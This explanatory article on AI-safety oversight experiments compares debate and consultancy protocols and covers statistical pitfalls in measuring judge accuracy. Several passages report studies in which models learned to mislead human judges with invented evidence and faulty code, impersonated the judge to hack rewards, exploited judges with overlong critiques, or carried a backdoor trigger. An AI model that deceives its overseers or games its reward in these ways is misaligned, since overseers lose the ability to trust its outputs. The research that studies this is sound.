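When the judge works alone, ASD is the AI's reward for arguing whatever the judge already believed. On these easy problems, the judge was usually right without help. By the simplified formula, the judge's average probability for the correct answer was about 81% alone and 84% to 86% after debate. With 100 questions, a gain of three to five points is weak evidence that debate helps the judge.

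The gap between debate and consultancy is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate, because a single argument without conversation scored much higher than consultancy. But the instructions also differed. The researchers told consultants that their arguments didn't have to be correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The AIs that wrote a single argument got the debaters' instructions, which said that an opponent would argue the other side. An AI told to expect an opponent may lie less boldly, so a fairer test would give both groups the same instructions.

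### Is random consultancy too weak a baseline?

The usual baseline is consultancy with randomly assigned sides. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that beating it shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. That is useful to know, but it doesn't help researchers find the best protocol. Elasky and colleagues add that consultancy can be artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse.

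Using the unaided judge as the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because if the debaters can quote from a hidden story, the debate judge has more information than the unaided one. Open consultancy is a harder baseline to beat, but debate still beat it by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three of Elasky and colleagues' five model pairings. So debate's advantage doesn't always depend on a weak baseline.

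Assigning sides at random also helps because we can then calculate how much the adviser gains from honesty from the judge's accuracy. Suppose an adviser earns one point for persuading the judge and nothing otherwise. Its average reward for honesty is *t* − *f*, where *t* and *f* are its chances of persuading the judge when it argues for the correct and the incorrect answer. If it argues each side equally often, this difference equals twice the judge's accuracy minus one, so the two are the same measure on different scales. The 74% accuracy in human consultancy corresponds to a difference of 48 percentage points, and the 84% in human debate to 68. The two measures are no longer equivalent when the adviser chooses its own side or when its reward depends on the judge's exact confidence.

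Random consultancy is an odd baseline for a tool that people will consult, since nobody would choose an adviser that lies half the time. It is more reasonable for studying training, where researchers want to know how much reward the AI would get by lying.

### Is the verdict the product or the training signal?

The case for measuring accuracy is strongest when people use the verdict directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in deployment, the overseer is often someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That person needs to judge the answer correctly. If the model answers honestly 99% of the time, the reward it would have earned by lying in those cases makes little difference to the user.

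When a model is trained on a judge's verdicts, the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong solutions matters more than the judge's accuracy. Suppose 75% of a model's solutions are correct. A lenient judge approves everything, while a harsh judge approves only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The lenient judge is 75% accurate and the harsh judge only 45%, but the lenient judge rewards correct and wrong solutions equally, so its verdicts can't teach the model to be correct more often. The harsh judge rewards correct solutions at three times the rate of wrong ones, so training on its verdicts could still improve the model.

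How large the gap needs to be depends on how strongly the model responds to it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model this by assuming that the AI argues for the truth with probability

*e*^(ASD/β) / (1 + *e*^(ASD/β))

where a smaller β means a stronger response to reward. With an ASD of 0.29, the AI argues for the truth 57% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 0.1. An AI that always takes the higher reward needs only a positive gap, however small. But it would also lie on any question where the gap is negative, even if the average is positive, which is one reason to look at worst-case scores as well.

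### Can models told to lie stand in for models that have learned to?

To calculate ASD, researchers need to see how an AI would defend a false answer, so they instruct it to argue for one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models simulating dishonesty reasonably well. The GPT-4 consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues did not simulate it well. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%), perhaps because its lies were unconvincing. With a win-or-lose reward, honesty earned GPT-4 about 61 points more than lying, compared with 48 for the human consultants. A protocol can therefore look better than it is when the AI being tested is bad at lying.

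Training can also produce dishonesty without any instruction to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to win approval. One model answered questions about long passages and another wrote programs. People with limited time judged the models' outputs from before and after training.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. For questions about passages, people approved 65% of wrong answers with one of the two reward systems, up from 41%. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people usually tried.

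Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. The detector had been nearly perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. It did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training. This is good evidence that findings about deliberately induced deception may not carry over to deception that emerges from ordinary training. It doesn't prove that instructed liars are less persuasive than trained ones, because the study didn't compare the two directly.

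A newer experiment suggests that training with rewards can soon override an instruction to lie. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, told a model to give wrong answers to maths problems and then rewarded it for convincing a judge. At first the model gave wrong answers as told, and sometimes revealed the instruction. Later in training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. Kenton and colleagues left the harder case, in which a model has learned to be dishonest, for future work.

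For now, an ASD based on instructed liars is best treated as an estimate for those liars only. Researchers could recalculate it after training a model to win under the protocol, and the new ASD would also reflect any false arguments the model had learned.

### What happens when models train against a judge?

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested training directly. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote solutions to maths problems, and a weaker, fixed model judged whether the final answers were right. The reward for each solution was determined by the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution and was rewarded by the share of votes against it. The same model learned both roles, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure progress.

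Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, among other tricks. The judge's approvals became less reliable signs that an answer was correct. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key.

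The difference in peak accuracy is small. Avoiding the later decline matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But some of that stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

Debate also let the critic exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. If a critic always wins, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the reward for honesty disappears. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain subtle errors. Carro and colleagues describe a similar mix of results elsewhere, where training against a weaker judge raised accuracy in maths even as the debaters learned to exploit that judge. The harsh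 judge in the earlier example shows how both can happen at once.

It remains unclear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions to 28 programming, logic and formal proof problems and selecting those most likely to win. On the programming and proof problems, selecting solutions that pleased a judge without a critic raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic countered this, but selecting the most effective criticisms brought no significant further gain.

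Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their preliminary experiments, training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one. Selection can only choose among arguments that a model already produces, whereas training can teach the model new tricks that a fixed critic may not catch. That might explain the disagreement, but so might the different models and tasks. Training the same model once against a fixed critic and once against one that learns, on the same problems and at the same learning rate, would help separate these explanations.

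## How can an average over easy and hard questions mislead?

Human oversight can help most with questions that people can't answer or check by themselves. On questions that judges could have answered alone, a rise in accuracy may only mean that the protocol reduced careless mistakes, so it is weak evidence that judges can assess arguments about things they don't understand.

Researchers still use many questions that are easy to check, because they need a reliable answer key. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal chose programming and logic tasks for *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) so that a computer could verify the answers, although their real interest is in work such as research proposals. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on harder questions. On some, both debaters' best arguments might be too complex for the judge to follow, and the debate would end in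 stalemate.

Suppose a test has 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones. Unaided judges get 90% of the easy questions right and 50% of the hard ones, so their average is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. Protocol A raises accuracy on easy questions to 98% but lowers it on hard ones to 45%, perhaps because the AI corrects the judges' careless errors but also persuades them to accept its own mistakes. Protocol B leaves accuracy on easy questions at 90% and raises it on hard ones to 62%.

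| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average, 30% hard | Average, 50% hard | Average, 70% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 90% | 50% | 78.0% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Protocol A | 98% | 45% | 82.1% | 71.5% | 60.9% |
| Protocol B | 90% | 62% | 81.6% | 76.0% | 70.4% |

On the original test, A's average is half a point higher than B's, although A makes judges less accurate on the questions where they most need help. If *h* is the share of hard questions, A's average is 98 − 53*h* and B's is 90 − 28*h*. The two are equal when *h* is 0.32, so replacing three of the 70 easy questions with hard ones would put B ahead. Judges do worse with A than with no help once more than about 62% of the questions are hard.

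### Opposite trends behind a flat average

Carro and colleagues found a real case of this with AI judges. They wrote either a true or a false general belief about the topic into each judge's instructions, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. This made every question easy for the well-informed judges and hard for the misinformed ones. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were as follows.

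| Judge's starting belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |
| Both groups | 52.3% → 50.8% | 51.5% → 48.0% |

The average did not change significantly under either debate or consultancy, and the two protocols ended less than three points apart. But debate moved judges further towards their initial beliefs, while consultancy moved both groups towards 50%.

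If a consultant argues for each answer equally often, judges who defer to the consultant move towards 50% accuracy, whether they started above or below it. Deference could therefore explain why misinformed judges improved under consultancy, even if the consultant didn't correct them.

The changes after the debate are small. The percentages are consistent with 198 judgments in each group, with four more correct verdicts among the well-informed judges and ten fewer among the misinformed. But the pattern appeared again, more strongly, when Carro and colleagues used a panel of three copies of the model. After the debate, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among well-informed judges and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among misinformed ones. After the judges discussed the case, accuracy fell to 84.7% in the well-informed group and rose to 15.3% in the misinformed group. Average accuracy stayed between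 50% and 51% throughout.

After debate, GPT-5.2's average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 52.5%, but its accuracy when it held a false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Since the true-belief and false-belief groups were the same size, its accuracy with a true belief must have risen from about 86% to 99%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%, which accounted for most of the ten-point rise in its average.

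It is unclear how far these results apply to people who hold false beliefs. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may find these instructions contradictory, so some of the changes may reflect how it resolved the conflict rather than how well it judged the arguments.

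### Why the size of a gain depends on the scale

Easy questions also leave little room for improvement. If judges are already right 90% of the time, a protocol can raise their accuracy by at most ten percentage points. This limit is called a *ceiling effect*.

Log-odds have no ceiling, so using them can lead to a different conclusion from the same results. An increase of 0.8 in log-odds takes one judge from 50% to 69% accuracy, a gain of 19 percentage points, and another from 90% to 95%, a gain of only 5. The protocol helped the first judge almost four times as much in percentage points, but it helped both equally in log-odds.

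In experiments by Carro and colleagues, for example, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among people, and from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 when the researchers gave it no starting belief. The human gain is about three times as large in percentage points (16.3 against 5.6) but only about a quarter larger in log-odds (0.66 against 0.52). Whether debate helped people much more than it helped GPT-5.2 therefore depends on the scale.

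*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) discusses this problem in memory experiments where the chance of a correct answer falls more over time in one condition than in another. Researchers want to know how much information people have lost, but the chance of a correct answer may not fall in proportion to that loss. Depending on how the two are related, people in the first condition could be forgetting faster than people in the second, at the same rate or even more slowly.

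Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an example from Loftus. On a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, so equal increases in speed save different amounts of time. Wagenmakers and colleagues add that ceiling effects are only the most visible form of this problem, which can arise even when no score is near a limit. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a later article on the same subject, lists right-or-wrong outcomes among the cases where a difference between effects can appear or disappear depending on the scale.

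The claim that a protocol helps more on hard questions is therefore often ambiguous. Suppose protocol B also raised accuracy on easy questions, from 90% to 94%. Its gain would be larger on hard questions in percentage points (12 against 4) but larger on easy questions in log-odds (0.55 against 0.49).

Some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order, such as percentages or log-odds. On all such scales, Protocol A raises accuracy on easy questions and lowers it on hard ones, and judges are more accurate on hard questions with B than with A. Disagreements about scale arise only when researchers compare the sizes of two changes in the same direction.

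Percentage points are the natural choice when the number of mistakes matters. On 1,000 hard questions, a 12-point gain means 120 fewer wrong verdicts. Berrington de González and Cox (2007) make a similar case for public health, where differences in probability translate directly into numbers of people at risk. If the claim is that a protocol improves people's reasoning more on hard questions than on easy ones, no scale is obviously correct, and it is safer to report both scales.

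### When did debate help in the 2026 experiments?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy. They didn't divide their results by question difficulty, but they did vary how hard the same questions were for the judge. For 976 programming problems, they kept the transcripts and replaced the judge, a smaller Qwen model, with a larger one. They also tried a simpler prompt that no longer told the judge to be sceptical.

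| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Smaller judge, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Larger judge, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Larger judge, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 (not significant) |

The score under consultancy rose as the judge became better at assessing solutions by itself, while the score under debate hardly changed. Testing only the larger judge might have made debate seem barely worth the effort, and testing only the smaller judge with the original prompt would have exaggerated debate's value.

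Debate levelled off at about 0.84 because the critic's own performance limited the judges' performance. In the three model pairings where debate helped, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had nothing to add. Judges in those pairings also checked solutions less often once a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is the better assessor and the judge checks its claims, but stress that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

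This suggests that debate helps most on questions of intermediate difficulty, which are too hard for the judge but not for the critic. In a later version of their online account, Elasky and colleagues report that the smaller Qwen judge's recall, the share of solutions of a given kind that it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. As with wrong advisers, part of the drop is probably because the questions the critic got wrong were harder.

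In the same account, debate with the smaller Qwen judge raised plain accuracy by 7.6 points over consultancy, and raised *balanced accuracy*, which gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, by 14.3 points. About 74% of the solutions were correct, so these figures imply a gain of roughly 28 points on incorrect solutions and almost none on correct ones. The incorrect solutions probably came mostly from the harder problems, so this is indirect evidence that debate helped mainly on harder problems.

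Carro and colleagues also suspect that debate works best when the ability gap between judge and debater is moderate. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell in accuracy from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate (p = 0.068), perhaps because it was too close in ability to the debaters. Gemma-3-4B, a much weaker model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < 0.01). But people improved, although their gap with the debaters was presumably the largest. People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the others, but the difference was not significant. Carro and colleagues call their explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

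A training experiment gives some support to the idea that weaker judges have more to gain. Kenton and colleagues (2026) let the model that wrote a solution reply to its critic. With a deliberately weakened judge, the reply kept verdicts reliable for longer and brought the model's accuracy close to the level it reached with the standard judge and no reply. With the standard judge, the reply showed no benefit in preliminary runs. Elasky and colleagues found that replies added nothing even with weak judges, but they didn't train any models, so the two results don't conflict.

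Faulty questions tend to end up in the hard group, because nearly everyone appears to get them wrong. Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong. This looked like a failure on the hardest questions. But in their May paper, Elasky and colleagues traced debate's high rate of apparent false approvals on one set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, to errors in the tasks and their tests. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but its test required one entry fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge agreed with them, yet the test marked their programs wrong.

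### Can calibration errors cancel out?

Averages can mislead about confidence too. Suppose the unaided judges in the worked example can't tell easy questions from hard ones and always state 78% confidence. They are right 78% of the time, so their calibration looks perfect, with an ECE of zero. But they are underconfident by 12 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 28 points on the hard ones. Calculating ECE separately for the two groups and weighting the results by the number of questions gives 0.168.

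Psychologists call this pattern the *hard–easy effect* and disagree about its cause. One explanation is that a bias stops people from lowering their confidence enough when questions get harder. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argued that researchers had paid too little attention to statistical explanations.

Some of the effect arises because confidence in the chosen answer to a two-choice question can only run from 50% to 100%. A judge who gets every easy question right therefore can't be overconfident on them, and one who gets half of the hard questions right can't be underconfident on those. Chance also contributes. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if judges happen to do badly on some questions, those questions look harder and the judges look more overconfident.

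Suppose 20 judges answer each question in a set where all the questions are equally difficult. Every judge has a 75% chance of being right and reports 75% confidence, so calibration is perfect. If researchers use these same answers to divide the questions into an easier and a harder half, accuracy will be about 83% in one half and 67% in the other. Purely by chance, the judges will seem underconfident by eight points on the "easy" questions and overconfident by eight on the "hard" ones.

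In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) worked out mathematically when the effect must appear and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all situations, so finding it is poor evidence of a psychological bias. The judges who always say 78% are behaving sensibly if they know their overall accuracy but can't recognise a hard question.

For oversight, whether some questions really are harder matters more than whether judges are biased. An organisation that rechecks only verdicts given with less than 70% confidence will recheck none of these judges' verdicts, although half of their verdicts on hard questions are wrong. But in the example with 20 judges per question, there are no hard questions to miss, and the apparent overconfidence would disappear if researchers sorted the questions using other people's answers.

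### When is the average the right measure?

The average is the right measure if a test has the same mix of easy and hard questions as people will face in practice, and every mistake is equally harmful. In an organisation where 30% of questions are hard, protocol A would produce slightly fewer errors than B, at 17.9 per hundred verdicts against 18.4. It would be odd to reject A just because its benefits come from easy questions, since a wrong verdict on an easy question can still do harm.

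This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. Nearly all of A's errors are on hard questions, so if those errors do just 10% more harm than errors on easy questions, the two protocols are about equally good, and any larger difference favours B. Errors on hard questions may well be more harmful, because people are less likely to notice them later.

The average is also more precise. Suppose 200 people per protocol judge one question each, 140 an easy one and 60 a hard one. The 95% margin of error for the difference between A and B is about 6.5 points for the average but nearly 18 points for the hard questions alone, so the true 17-point difference on hard questions could easily fail to reach statistical significance. A single average also gives researchers less freedom to search through groups of questions for a favourable result.

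Separate results for easy and hard questions are more useful when the mix in practice is unknown or likely to change, because readers can use them to calculate the average for a new mix. They can't recover the separate figures from the average alone. Separate results can also show when using a different protocol for each type of question would be better than using one for everything. If an organisation could tell in advance which questions were hard, it could use A for the easy ones and B for the hard ones, and its judges would be right 87.2% of the time.

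## How can a study measure the effect on hard questions?

To measure a protocol's effect on hard questions, researchers first have to decide which questions are hard, without looking at how judges performed under the protocol. The choice of questions can also hide a benefit. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that longer debates worked no better than short ones, but they used grade-school maths problems, and they note that theory predicts a benefit from extra turns only on more complex problems.

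### Ways to define difficulty in advance

The most direct measure of a question's difficulty is how accurately a separate group of people answers it without help. On two-choice questions, a score near 50% means people know nothing useful, while a score well below 50% means something about the question misleads them. The difference matters because a protocol that supplies missing information may not correct a false belief.

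Researchers can also measure a question's difficulty by how long a competent person needs to solve it. This suits programming and mathematics, and it gives a scale rather than a yes-or-no label. But some questions that take a long time are routine, and some that take little time are very hard.

Experts disagree about many of the questions where oversight matters most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Most protocols break a hard task into easier parts and assume that one person can judge each part correctly, but experts may still disagree about some of the parts. If they do, an experiment has no reliable answer key.

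The gap in accuracy between experts and laypeople comes closest to what oversight experiments need. If experts get 95% of a group of questions right and laypeople get 55%, the answer key is trustworthy and a protocol has plenty of room to improve laypeople's accuracy. But the gap is small both when everyone finds a question easy and when everyone finds it hard, so researchers should also report expert accuracy.

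### What the QuALITY filter selects

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish et al., 2021) gave five people 40 seconds per question to skim or search the text, then five more seconds to choose one of four answers. It counted a question as hard if most of them got it wrong. Three to five other people read the whole text and answered with no time limit. Michael et al. and Khan et al. used only the hard questions that all of these untimed readers got right.

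The rule works well for creating a knowledge gap, but "hard" here may mean little more than "hard to find with a keyword search". Untimed readers said hard questions needed at least a third of the text 26.1% of the time, only slightly more often than easy ones (21.7%).

Requiring every untimed reader to be right also leaves out questions that experts find hard. Pang and colleagues dropped 883 of their 7,620 questions, or 12%, because readers didn't agree on an answer or most of them called the question ambiguous or unanswerable. Many of these were probably bad questions, but some may have been good questions that careful readers struggled with. The stricter requirement removes more of these good, hard questions.

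Requiring every untimed reader to answer correctly doesn't remove all the questions that some careful readers would get wrong. If 80% of careful readers would answer a question correctly, three readers will all get it right 51% of the time, and five readers 33% of the time. Of the questions used by Michael and colleagues, 59% had only three untimed readers. Even so, results on these questions mostly concern cases that are hard for the judge but manageable for the debaters, and they provide little evidence about questions at the limit of the debaters' own ability.

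### When the questions are hard for the debaters too

In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to create a more realistic gap by asking people who couldn't program to judge debates about code. The judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output was right. They could also search the web. The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project in that form.

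In the first pilot, the functions were fairly easy and GPT-4 Turbo argued badly for the wrong outputs. When one judge pressed a consultant for evidence, the consultant appealed to the function's supposed abstract meaning instead. Some judges also worked out the answer themselves. The second pilot used harder functions and Claude 3 Opus, which made too many mistakes whichever side it argued, such as claiming as a consultant that 14 is less than 5.

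The researchers did not treat this as a negative result for debate, because judges did so well with a lone consultant that the pilots never produced the situation of interest, in which a persuasive expert exploits a layperson's ignorance. Current models are much better programmers, so the mistakes on harder functions would probably be less of a problem today. But a model trained to be honest may still defend falsehoods poorly. A useful check is to report how often dishonest consultants succeed at each level of difficulty. If they almost never do, the questions are too easy for the judges or the AI isn't arguing well enough.

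### The trap of sorting by the baseline

Suppose researchers have no separate group, so they use the unaided answers both to pick out the hard questions and as the baseline for measuring improvement. Imagine 1,000 questions that are all equally difficult, with a true accuracy of 70%, and five people answering each one. The number of right answers will vary by chance:

| Right answers out of five | Share of questions |
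|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 30.9% |
| 4 | 36.0% |
| 5 | 16.8% |

About 163 questions will have two or fewer right answers, and their average accuracy will be 36%. If researchers call these questions hard and give them to new judges along with a protocol that has no effect, accuracy will return to about 70%, and the protocol will seem to have added 34 points. Accuracy on the 168 questions that everyone got right will fall from 100% to 70%, as if the protocol did harm on easy questions. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it happens because extreme results are partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the new judges.

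Sorting by a judge's own first answer has the same effect. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, the consultant argued for the judge's initial wrong answer in 90 consultancy sessions, and the judge switched to the right answer in 18.9% of them. In another 135 sessions, the consultant argued for the judge's initial right answer, and accuracy fell from 100% to 89.6%. These changes are poor evidence that arguing for a wrong answer corrects judges or that arguing for the right one misleads them. Some judges probably distrusted the consultant, and others may have been guessing at the start. Across all 225 sessions, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%.

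A randomised comparison avoids this problem. Researchers choose the hard questions using old data, randomly assign new judges to the protocol or a control condition, and compare only the new judgements. In the example, both groups would score about 70% and the worthless protocol would show no effect. Some questions would still be mislabelled, but that only makes the hard group a little easier than it should be. QuALITY also uses the rule "two or fewer right out of five", so its hard set must contain some mislabelled questions. The debate studies used different people as judges, so the mislabelling doesn't bias their comparisons.

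Regression to the mean may also have inflated the main result of Carro and colleagues, whose debate group improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. All five groups had roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the topic, and the other four began between 50% and 52%, so the debate group's low start was probably partly bad luck. Nobody answered twice without any treatment, so we can't tell how much the debate group would have improved anyway.

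Two of the other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before their discussions began. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten points instead of sixteen. Comparing only final answers avoids the problem if the groups were otherwise alike. People who had read a debate were ten points more accurate in their final answers than the consultancy group (58.6% against 48.8%), but a standard test of that difference gives p = 0.11.

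### A model with judges and questions

Once the questions have labels, researchers can estimate the effects together with a *mixed model*, a regression that allows for differences between judges and between questions:

log-odds of a correct verdict = *b₀* + *b₁* × debate + *b₂* × hard + *b₃* × debate × hard + judge effect + question effect

Here "debate" is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy, and "hard" is 1 for a hard question and 0 for an easy one. Suppose a typical judge scores 90% on easy questions under either protocol, but scores 60% on hard questions with consultancy and 70% with debate.

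| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *b₀* | Log-odds for consultancy on easy questions | 2.20 |
| *b₁* | Effect of debate on easy questions | 0 |
| *b₂* | Effect of difficulty under consultancy | −1.79 |
| *b₃* | Extra effect of debate on hard questions | 0.44 |

Adding all four gives 0.85, which is the log-odds of 70%. The protocol term *b₁* is the effect of debate on easy questions only, though it is easy to misread as the overall effect. The effect on hard questions is *b₁* + *b₃*. Whether *b₃* differs from zero depends partly on using log-odds rather than percentages.

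The judge effect is how much better or worse a particular judge is than the typical judge, and the question effect is how much easier or harder a particular question is than the typical question in its group. The model treats both as random draws from a larger population. This seems natural for judges, since the experiment is meant to teach us about judges in general rather than those particular 50 people. The same reasoning applies to the questions, though researchers often forget this.

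Questions can differ far more than judges do. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues fitted a mixed model to the log-odds of the probability that judges gave to the correct answer. The standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and only 0.29 between judges. From a typical 70%, the probability would fall to 50% on a question one standard deviation harder, but only to 64% with a judge one standard deviation worse. Every judge saw GPT-4's answer, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and this presumably explains part of the variation between questions.

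If both protocols use the same questions, differences in general difficulty largely cancel out, but differences in how much the protocol helps on each question do not. Suppose debate adds ten points on average, but the gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With twelve hard questions, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 13 points either side of the estimate, even with thousands of judges. With 100 hard questions, it would extend about four. A more complete model therefore adds a term that lets the protocol's effect vary by question.

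Researchers have found these models hard to fit. Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges but not between questions. They checked whether verdicts on the same question tended to agree and saw little sign of it, but with only about 1.5 human sessions per question in each condition, the check could easily have missed a real pattern. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, each person answered four questions, and each question received four answers on average. Some of the planned models with both kinds of effect failed to converge (the software never settled on an estimate), so the researchers also reported simpler ones. Researchers can check whether a planned model will work by simulating data before the experiment.

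### How many judgements does it take?

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of independent judgements needed in each arm (each protocol's group):

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% against 70%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 judgements on hard questions per arm. If only 30% of the test questions are hard, each arm needs nearly 1,200 judgements in total.

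Showing that debate helps *more* on hard questions than on easy ones takes many more judgements than showing that it helps on hard questions, because the estimate combines the errors of four percentages instead of two. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on hard questions and from 85% to 90% on easy ones. Detecting the five-point difference in gains would take about 2,100 judgements in each of the four groups, or 8,400 in total. Testing the effect on hard questions alone would take about 700 in total.

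| Study | Judges | Questions | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debate and consultancy | up to 19 | about 1.5 sessions per question in each condition | 250 |
| Khan and colleagues, final test | 21 | 47 | 953 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 121 | 896 |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 | 192 | 768 |
| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | 106 | 48 | 5,088 |
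| Carro and colleagues, debate and consultancy | 172 | up to 100 | 172 |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 | 4 | 369 |

None of these studies is large in every respect. The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues has by far the most judgements, but they cover only 48 questions, twelve of which GPT-4 got wrong. Its main test compared people's total scores, so strictly it supports conclusions only about other people answering the same 48 questions. Khan and colleagues collected about 20 judgements per question, so their 953 judgements carry less information about new questions than 953 judgements on different questions would.

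Small studies also miss real effects. If the true accuracies were 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy, an experiment the size of Michael and colleagues' would reach statistical significance only about 46% of the time. An experiment the size of Carro and colleagues', with 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges, would reach significance about 28% of the time if the true accuracies were 70% and 60%.

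Carro and colleagues planned for an interaction between the protocol and people's prior beliefs. They calculated that 200 participants would be enough to detect a "medium" effect, and they recruited 507. But this conventional label is misleading for right-or-wrong verdicts. With two protocols and accuracies near 50%, a medium interaction would mean that switching protocol helped one group of judges by 50 percentage points more than the other. The four-point difference they saw between less and more confident judges was, unsurprisingly, inconclusive.

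A study can use only hard questions, as the QuALITY studies did, so that every judgement is about the questions that matter most. Without easy questions for comparison, those studies can show that debate helps on hard questions, but not that it helps more on them than on easy ones. For most purposes, the benefit seems to outweigh this limitation.

### Wrong answers in the key

The answer key is probably also wrong more often on QuALITY's hard questions than on its easy ones. Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions and took the majority vote, which matched the key on 97.0% of easy questions but only 89.1% of hard ones. Some of the mismatches must be the new readers' mistakes, so these figures don't measure the error rate directly. Khan and colleagues treat 89% as a lower bound for expert accuracy on their own, more strictly filtered questions. Michael and colleagues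 estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% for a similar selection.

Even that ceiling may be slightly too low. Michael and colleagues told judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and a debater or judge can sometimes guess what the writer was thinking even when the key is wrong. That skill wouldn't help with a real question that has no writer or answer key.

Random errors in the answer key shrink the measured gain, so uneven error rates can create a false difference between easy and hard questions. If 7.5% of the hard key and 1% of the easy key are wrong, a true gain of ten points will look like 8.5 points on hard questions and 9.8 on easy ones. This 1.3-point difference is small compared with the sampling error in most studies, but collecting more judgements won't remove it.

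Experts can recheck the answer key for errors, but they should do so before the experiment or without knowing the judges' verdicts. Michael and colleagues reviewed the sessions in which judges had been wrong and attributed 13% of the mistakes in human debate and 4% in human consultancy to bad questions, which is consistent with three mistakes out of 24 and one out of 25. Removing those three debates would raise debate accuracy from 84.4% to 86.1%, but this would be unfair because debates in which the judge agreed with a faulty key would still count as correct.

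### Measuring the worst cases

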